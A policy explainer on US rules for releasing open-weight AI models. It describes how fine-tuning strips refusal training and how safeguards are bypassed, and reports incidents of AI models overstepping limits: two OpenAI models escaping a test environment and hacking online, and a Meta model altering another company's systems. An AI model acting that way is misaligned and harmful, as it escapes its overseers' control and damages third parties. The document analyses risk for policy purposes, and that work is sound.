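# Promoting American open-weight AI models while guarding against catastrophic misuse

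## Open-weight models and the two aims of US policy

An AI model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Since July 2025 the US government has encouraged American companies to publish such models, partly so that the rest of the world builds on them instead of Chinese ones. It has also promised to examine how the most capable models might help someone planning a biological or cyber attack. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can accommodate both policies fairly easily, but one that publishes its weights gives up most of its means of stopping misuse later, so it must rely almost entirely on precautions it takes before release.

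### What a developer publishes

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It turns the text it is given into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training, the expensive part, adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

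A model's weights are stored as a file. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 952 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about 1.9 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips.

The developer of a closed model, or a partner, keeps the file, and users reach the model only through a service, where they send text and get text back. Some companies also let customers adjust the model through that service, but the adjusted version still runs on machines the company controls.

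People often call open-weight models "open source", but most are less open than that label implies. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who builds such models, reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code, such as Ai2's OLMo models. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much of the data but not all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Scientists need the data and code to reproduce a model, but someone who wants to misuse it needs only the weights, which are enough to run and change it.

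Licences do little to alter this. They will not deter someone prepared to break the law on biological weapons. Some are permissive, such as those on DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Others carry conditions, such as the licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which requires a separate agreement from services that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited.

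Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training because the model already has its general abilities and the new examples only shift the weights somewhat. Developers also use it for safety. In refusal training, they show the model dangerous requests paired with refusals until it is likely to decline such requests. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to comply with them.

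### What changes after publication

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it. It can spot a run of suspicious requests, close the account behind them and put filters on what goes in and comes out. Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer sees none of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that it also loses the ability to trace a particular misuse back to its source. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. It has an interest in openness, which makes its frankness about the risks more persuasive.)

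A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a download page, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. A developer in doubt therefore has a reason to keep a model closed at first, since it can still release the weights later, although users lose something from the delay.

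Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. When the provider of a closed model finds a flaw, it can fix the model for all users at once. An open-weight developer can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Legitimate users may be slow to do so, and an attacker who can exploit the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusal training, and an attacker can get these examples by prompting the safety-trained model itself. Once a skilled team has stripped the refusals from a model and uploaded the result, people with no skill can download it. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to flag the change.

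The risk from releasing a model's weights depends partly on the model's size. The largest models need so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This limits the risk somewhat, but less than it might seem, because people can rent the hardware. Closed models are vulnerable too, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate. The main difference is that the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack it discovers, which the developer of an open model largely can't do.

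### Uplift and marginal risk

Two measures recur in arguments about whether a release is too dangerous, and people easily confuse them.

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what that person could do without it. A novice who wants to make a pathogen already has textbooks and search engines, so the uplift is whatever the model adds to those. Uplift also depends on the person's expertise, since an explanation that gets a beginner past an obstacle may not help a trained virologist. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

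Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. A model could give a novice a great deal of uplift and still add little risk if an equally helpful model has been on the internet for six months. The marginal risk could be high even with modest uplift if the model were the first that people could use without going through a monitored service.

Defenders of open release tend to prefer marginal risk as the test, which is sensible because withholding something already available protects nobody. But each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that no release may raise the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack by more than a tenth of its level at the time. Ten successive releases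 that each raise it by the full tenth would multiply the chance by about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power), even though every developer followed the rule.

### What open weights are good for

The same properties that make open-weight models useful also worry security officials, so it is hard to design a ban that reduces the danger without losing the benefits.

Research benefits most clearly from open weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to read and alter its weights, which an ordinary paid service doesn't allow. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its model, and let testers attack it with the tools a real adversary would have. Safety researchers have fine-tuned open models and learned a good deal about how refusal training fails. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will find a serious flaw, though Bengio and colleagues add that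 it doesn't guarantee this.

Privacy and control matter more to businesses and public bodies. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. Interconnects, in *The White House's plan for open models*, says such uses are slowly growing in health care. A user with its own copy can also keep using the version it depends on if the supplier retires it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI and chooses examples that support it, describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

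Open models are usually cheaper too, though the saving varies a lot with the comparison. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported a test of web-page design in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), against $50 for Claude Fable 5. Mozilla found a much smaller saving on a broader index of ability, where the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader.

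Cheap access also lets more companies compete. Few can afford to train a leading model, but many can build a product on one that somebody else has published, which limits the power of the few companies that train them. Some supporters value open models mainly for this reason. Lambert writes that one of their motives is the question of how anyone could trust a single group to govern such a powerful technology.

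Finally, defenders use these models. A security team can adapt one to search its own software for weaknesses without sending unpatched code to an outside company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so he has a financial interest in promoting them, but the argument is still reasonably strong. It is weaker for biology, where a defender may need years to produce and distribute a vaccine, while a software company can sometimes issue a patch in days.

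Nobody has good measurements of the economic value of open-weight models or of their risk of catastrophic misuse. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models, so they used estimates for open-source software in general. As of July 2025, they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they did not treat this as proof of safety.

### The two aims

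The first aim is to spread American open models in place of Chinese ones. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that open models could become global standards in business and research and so have "geostrategic value", but it leaves the decision to publish with the developer. The second aim is to keep dangerous biological and cyber capability from spreading, and for this the plan promises government testing of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far). The plan addresses the two aims in separate parts, without mentioning misuse in the passage on open models or published weights in the one on testing.

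Events since then have made the first aim more urgent. CNA reported in July, in *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported that Hugging Face had found that most open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were derived from Chinese ones. That count includes models that were only converted to another format, many of them uploaded by the chipmaker AMD, so it probably overstates American dependence on Chinese models.

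For most open models, the two aims don't conflict. In the same Hugging Face data, models with fewer than a billion weights made up 83% of all downloads where the size was known, and those above 100 billion made up 1%. The aims conflict for the most capable models. A model good enough to win users from the best Chinese ones is also more likely to be good enough to help an attacker, who can download the same model a hospital does. However, a company that withholds its model does not remove the Chinese models already online.

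In late 2026, the main American developers of open-weight models include Ai2, Arcee AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection AI is a newcomer. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) covered the model in October. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

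### The order of a release decision

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing its weights immediately or withholding them. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access through its service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend this staged approach for models of moderate risk, and recommend suspending the release if a model crosses a threshold set in advance.

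The list below gives the rough order of an American developer's decision. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order, since some safeguards, such as leaving hazardous material out of the training data, have to come before there is a model to test.

1. Establish what federal policy asks before release.
2. Set a capability ceiling, a level of dangerous ability above which the company will not publish. This comes before testing, because a company that has already seen its results will find it tempting to draw the line just above them.
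3. Fine-tune the model for harm, to learn what a capable attacker could get out of it.
4. Compare the result with what people can already do using published weights and other tools.
5. Let outsiders test the model, among them CAISI, the Commerce Department body that does this for the government, and answer their objections.
6. Estimate whom a withheld release would delay, and for how long.
7. Choose safeguards that will still work when the developer has lost control of the file.
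8. Decide, and if the answer is yes, publish the safety evidence along with the weights.

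## What federal policy asks of a developer before release

Federal policy requires very little of an American company before it publishes a model's weights. Officials encourage open models in general, and the one review they have created for the most dangerous models reportedly excludes open ones. Closed models get much more federal attention. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two of its closed models offline for more than two weeks. State law, particularly California's, imposes firmer duties than federal policy does.

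### What the Action Plan requires, and of whom

The *2025 AI Action Plan* consists mostly of recommendations to federal agencies, and five of these recommendations follow its passage on open models. Agencies should help create a market where startups and academics can buy computing power without long contracts, give researchers more computing power, models and data through a pilot programme, and prepare a lasting version of that programme. They should also publish a new research strategy and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. None of the five recommendations requires anything of companies that publish weights. The plan describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer".

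Under the passage on national security, CAISI is to evaluate whether frontier systems pose cyber risks or could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It is to work "in partnership with" the developers, which implies that a company can decline. The passage doesn't exempt open models, so the developer of a frontier open model could reasonably expect an invitation to take part.

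Of the passages on open models, national security and biosecurity, only the last sets a requirement for anyone outside government. Institutions that receive federal funding for scientific research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting the institutions' word. The requirement would apply to universities and laboratories, and to AI companies only if they also do federally funded science.

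The biosecurity and national-security passages share one recommendation word for word, on building and updating evaluations. No recommendation links either passage to open weights. Biosecurity and open weights are still connected in practice, because a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer consulted, even one whose refusals have been stripped out. Screening is therefore one of the few protections that publishing a model's weights doesn't weaken. But the plan's screening requirement would miss a buyer with no federal funding, and the plan doesn't delay the release of capable open models until screening works. It also doesn't ask developers of frontier open models to finish CAISI's tests before publishing, a request that would have connected its support for open models with its aim of preventing misuse.

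### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The next federal step responded to closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The White House prepared an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, invited AI executives to a signing, and then abruptly cancelled the event. *No Gate, Just Sharing*, a compliance briefing from Tech Jacks Solutions, dates the cancellation to May 21 and describes officials revising the text towards voluntary sharing of models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the order that President Trump signed on June 2 nearly identical to the shelved draft, so it's unclear how much the delay changed.

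The signed text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. The government develops classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
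2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, so the public could wait longer. Under a separate part of the order, agencies form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. Together these arrangements could give defenders a head start. If a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, the supplier would ideally fix it before attackers get the model.

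The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. But the law firm Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn the review into an informal standard that companies feel they must meet. It also points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are classified.

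The order doesn't mention biology, so it gives no basis for including a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. This is somewhat reasonable, because vaccine makers could do little with 30 days' warning. But it leaves biological risk to be examined through CAISI's voluntary testing and by the companies themselves.

The order also does not mention open weights. Its threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of the developer's plans for the weights, so an open model capable enough at hacking could have met it. The exemption appeared two months after the order.

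### The framework shown to companies on August 4

The White House finished the framework by its internal deadline of August 1 and presented it to selected companies three days later. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous accounts of these meetings.

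According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by China's state news agency, describes a narrower test that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber skills on benchmarks would meet. On either account, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the likely candidates.

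Officials reportedly want to review models that are as close to launch as possible. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part.

Open models are exempt from all this. Axios also reported a clause under which nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as one for models made by American companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that Chinese open models are also outside the review in practice, because it depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with Washington.

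The exemption may not last. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that an open model could face review later if its capabilities jumped. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering extending the framework to open models generally. The reports describe no test that an exempt developer must run to detect such a jump before publication. If the developer learns of its model's hacking ability from users, a review would come too late to keep the weights private.

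Officials have said they are keeping the framework secret because of national security and because it is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because developers could use a published definition of a covered model to check whether the review applies, while attackers would learn very little from it.

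Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. They therefore rely on press reports for information about an exemption that matters more to them than to anyone else. On September 9, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the president a letter asking him to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

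### Why officials exempted open models

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption. One explanation from reporters and commentators is that open models weren't good enough to need the review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, noted that open models did not yet match the top American systems. The worst incidents of the summer also involved closed models. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and carried out, by Hugging Face's count, 17,600 hacking actions on the internet.

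Another explanation is that the administration wants more American open models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests this, and the explanation fits the Action Plan. A review would delay a small company's release and add legal fees, perhaps while a Chinese competitor published without a review.

Lobbying may also have mattered. In a July 24 letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies argued that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met the president and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meetings. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He says the campaign originally targeted possible restrictions on Chinese open models. The timing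 is suggestive, but nobody has published evidence that the lobbying changed the text.

The best of these arguments is that open models are weaker, but a capability threshold would already exclude weaker models without a separate exemption for open ones. The exemption affects only open models that would otherwise cross the threshold, which are the ones for which a review would be most useful.

MacCarthy illustrates this with Meta. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less strictly just because its weights would be public.

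Defenders of the exemption reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, but this understates the difference, since a closed developer controls the fine-tuning it offers. A better answer is that the June order's benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is no less relevant once its refusals are removed. If anything, the government should test the model without them.

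Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) raised the concern that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Helping American open developers catch up is part of the policy's purpose, so whether this is a flaw depends on one's view of the policy. The exclusion becomes a problem if a company chooses open release partly to avoid scrutiny.

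### Export controls and the pressure on closed models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that exposed the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

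Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls the following week. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and address them. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a review backed by such powers is voluntary in name only. The sequence of events supports this argument, since a company that had watched Anthropic lose its market overnight would think hard before refusing a request.

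The letter's legal basis is contested. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. The letter treated such use as an export, and an Anthropic customer sued.

Commerce's power over open weights is less clear. Putting a file where foreigners can download it looks more like an export than letting them send questions to a server, but export regulations generally don't cover technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule on model weights also excluded published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule. Commerce might try to stop a release by sending the developer a letter beforehand, which the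 developer could challenge in court. A letter sent after the weights are public would achieve little.

This difference in treatment could also undermine the aim of spreading American models. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators argued that the administration's unpredictable approach gives customers more reason to adopt Chinese open models. A business that has downloaded a model doesn't have to worry that the US government will cut off its access.

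### What state law requires anyway

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators had in them. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a simpler report. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

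The act has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers a public download. But a developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of fewer incidents to report. Its duty to explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download the model.

One definition in the act addresses marginal risk by letting developers disregard the risk from information already public in similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A company can therefore cite a textbook, but this provision doesn't let it discount a danger just because a Chinese open model gives the same answer.

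The computing threshold probably leaves out many open models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights in use at each step, times the number of text fragments in the training data. By that estimate, a model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion at a time and learns from 30 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, but such a model could still be good at hacking.

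New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Both laws face federal opposition. Ropes & Gray notes that a December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI rules, and that the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a developer should plan to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

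### A worked case

Suppose a large Californian company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and plans to publish the weights. The model finds and exploits unknown software flaws as well as any closed model.

It must:

- publish its safety framework and keep to it, including any limit on release that it has set for itself;
- publish the state-required report, with its risk assessments, by the time it releases the weights;
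- report critical safety incidents that it learns of;
- obey an export-control letter if Commerce sends one, unless a court blocks it.

Federal policy asks very little of a developer before release. The Action Plan envisages voluntary testing with CAISI. The August framework, as reported, doesn't ask the developer to submit its model. The developer could still approach the government under the June order, whose text has no exemption for open weights, though officials might say that the model doesn't qualify.

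The company decides everything else, including how much hacking ability is too much, whether to test the model with its refusals removed, whether to warn software suppliers, and when to publish. Even the California duties would not apply if the company had trained the model with less computation.

Now suppose the company keeps the weights and sells access. Its legal duties are almost the same, but the requests are much more demanding. Officials would expect it to:

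- ask whether the model counts as a covered frontier model;
- hand over a nearly finished version for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it;
- agree with the government on who those partners are;
- perhaps delay the public launch further, as OpenAI did.

Officially, the company may refuse all of this and launch when it likes, but it would risk a letter like Anthropic's. It could still respond to a problem after launch.

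The company could also start with a closed service and publish the weights later, the cautious approach that Tse and colleagues recommend. At first the model would be closed and state-of-the-art, so it might count as a covered frontier model. Publishing the weights on the first day might avoid the review. Unless the unpublished text deals with this, the framework gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to choose the riskier release.

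## Setting a capability ceiling before testing

Federal policy sets no level of dangerous capability above which an American company must keep its weights private, so each company has to choose its own. Several groups have proposed limits for companies or governments to adopt. The proposals differ on what to compare a model with and who can stop a release, so the same model could be released under one and withheld under another.

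### Why the limit comes first

By the time a developer has test results, it has spent a great deal on the model and may have announced a release date. Its staff can then find a reason to accept almost any result, such as that the test was too easy or that a competitor's model is nearly as good. Some of these reasons may be true, which makes them hard to resist. The developer also cannot undo a bad decision to publish the weights.

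OpenAI has shown how awkward it is to revise a limit late. It published the first version of its safety rules in 2023, long before its models came near the dangerous levels. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model would have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in those rules. Axios then reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the rules. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI was also responding to its models' breach of Hugging Face, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a limit that changes just as a model reaches it.

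A limit set in advance can also be wrong, because the company has to guess what the tests will show. One reasonable solution is to let the company tighten its limit at any time but loosen it only for models it hasn't yet tested.

### What a usable limit contains

A promise not to release dangerous models is too vague to stop anything. A usable limit needs:

- a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking;
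- a level that someone can measure, including the baseline for comparison;
- a test that shows whether the model has reached that level;
- a named person or body that decides;
- a consequence for reaching the level.

The best-known attempt is the High level in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the framework defines this separately for each domain. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definitions. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. In AI self-improvement, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI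 researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The fixed 2021 baseline is the best feature of the biological definition, because it stops small increases from accumulating unnoticed over successive releases. The weakest part is the word "meaningful", which leaves the exact level to the company's judgement. AI Lab Watch also notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests.

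Under its own rules, OpenAI won't deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. High is therefore not a ceiling for closed models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Sol after rating it High for cybersecurity. High is close to a ceiling for open-weight models, because most of the safeguards that could reduce the risk stop working once people download the weights. For self-improvement, a High rating triggers security controls, which publishing the weights would defeat.

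### What would stop a release, and who would decide

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available (NTIA, 2024). Under NTIA's *Recommendations*, officials would list specific risks and give each one a warning indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. If an indicator reached its threshold, they would consider a response, such as requiring a licence before release or controlling physical materials. They would restrict weights only if the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit.

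NTIA expected closed models to provide early evidence of dangerous abilities, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". It also cautioned against relying on a model's size, because Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. NTIA's report came out of a Biden executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, so its advice is now mostly of historical interest. The idea of a runway is still useful, but only if someone acts before open models catch up.

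Meta's February 2025 framework came closer to setting a ceiling. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta would stop developing it. Senior managers made these decisions. But Özcan and colleagues found that the framework didn't commit Meta to publishing its assessments, and that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing any. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had applied the limit.

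A company's limits also bind only that company. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that this standard shifts as existing models change and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

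Members of Congress have proposed taking part of the decision away from companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. As introduced, the bill sets no pass mark, so a dangerous test result would not by itself stop a release, although a developer's refusal to take part would. The same senators' 2023 outline went further by proposing that developers obtain a licence from an independent body.

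California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a clearer trigger. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the bill would have let a frontier developer certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme capabilities, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties. Otherwise the developer would have had to take precautions against misuse. A developer of open weights probably couldn't do that, so it could have published only models it could certify. The developer would have made the first judgement, and the state could have challenged it.

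Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release and put the burden of proof on the developer. They would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, so a lack of evidence would be enough to stop a full release. Tests are often inconclusive, as several companies' biological tests were in 2025, and under this proposal such a result would count against publishing the weights. NTIA, by contrast, wanted significant evidence of risk before any restriction. Özcan and colleagues would have AI safety institutes and outside experts assess models and set thresholds, while governments regulate.

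The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has the opposite concern, that American companies publish too little. Leading labs want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that labs which accept the exemption commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only if the models pass independent risk evaluations. Customers and politicians would notice any delay to a scheduled release, which would put pressure on the evaluators to pass the model. This plan therefore needs a threshold for failure set before testing even more than the others do.

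Outside evaluators can also be suspected of bias. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs stand to benefit from stricter scrutiny of open models, and that the Trump adviser David Sacks is among those who warn of regulatory capture. A published limit would reduce this danger somewhat, because it would make it harder for an evaluator to fail a rival's model without good reason.

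### Whether open weights need a lower limit

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues argued that an open-weight model should reach the danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They reason that a developer can assess a closed model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but has to assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights.

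Publishing the weights also widens the range of possible attackers, because it gives the model to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the model developer's own.

The case for a much lower limit for open models depends on closed services' safeguards working well, which they often don't. Suppose expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share the developer fails to block, times the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds. If a closed service blocks 90% of attempts and an open model blocks none, the open model is equally safe only if its unblocked attempts succeed a tenth as often. If the closed service blocks only half, the open model is equally safe when its attempts succeed half as often.

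Setting a lower capability limit for open models could also count the same danger twice. A developer that tests its open model with the refusals removed has already accounted for their loss. The lower limit must therefore be justified by the other controls that open models lack, such as account bans and filters outside the model, and by any extra attackers a free download attracts.

The main reply is that capability alone doesn't predict harm. An attacker also needs intent, materials and practical skill, and society can defend itself. NTIA made a similar point when it asked whether officials could address each risk better at some point other than the weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

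This reply is correct, but it weakens the case for the lower limit less than its supporters might hope. Besides capability, it also matters who can use the model and under what controls, and open release is usually worse on both. The strongest argument for openness is that it helps defenders, which Tse and colleagues include under "societal resilience". They consider a release unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what society can absorb. Open models may raise that level, particularly in cybersecurity.

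However, Tse and colleagues want developers to combine all these factors in one overall judgement. A company that wants to publish its model could then conclude, after seeing its results, that society has become more resilient. It would be safer to set the capability ceiling before testing and list the developments that would justify raising it, such as a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

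They label the three possible outcomes green (full release), yellow (restricted or staged release) and red (no release, because the model has exceeded the limit set for a domain such as biology). The developer decides in each case.

### What the law allows

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a company can set its own capability ceiling without raising a First Amendment problem. A ceiling imposed by the government might raise one if courts treat model weights as speech.

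The best-known precedent is from the 1990s, when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish encryption software. A federal appeals court held that source code, the text programmers write, can be protected expression, but it withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government settled before a new ruling. Other appeals courts have since protected source code, though one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that broke DVD copy protection.

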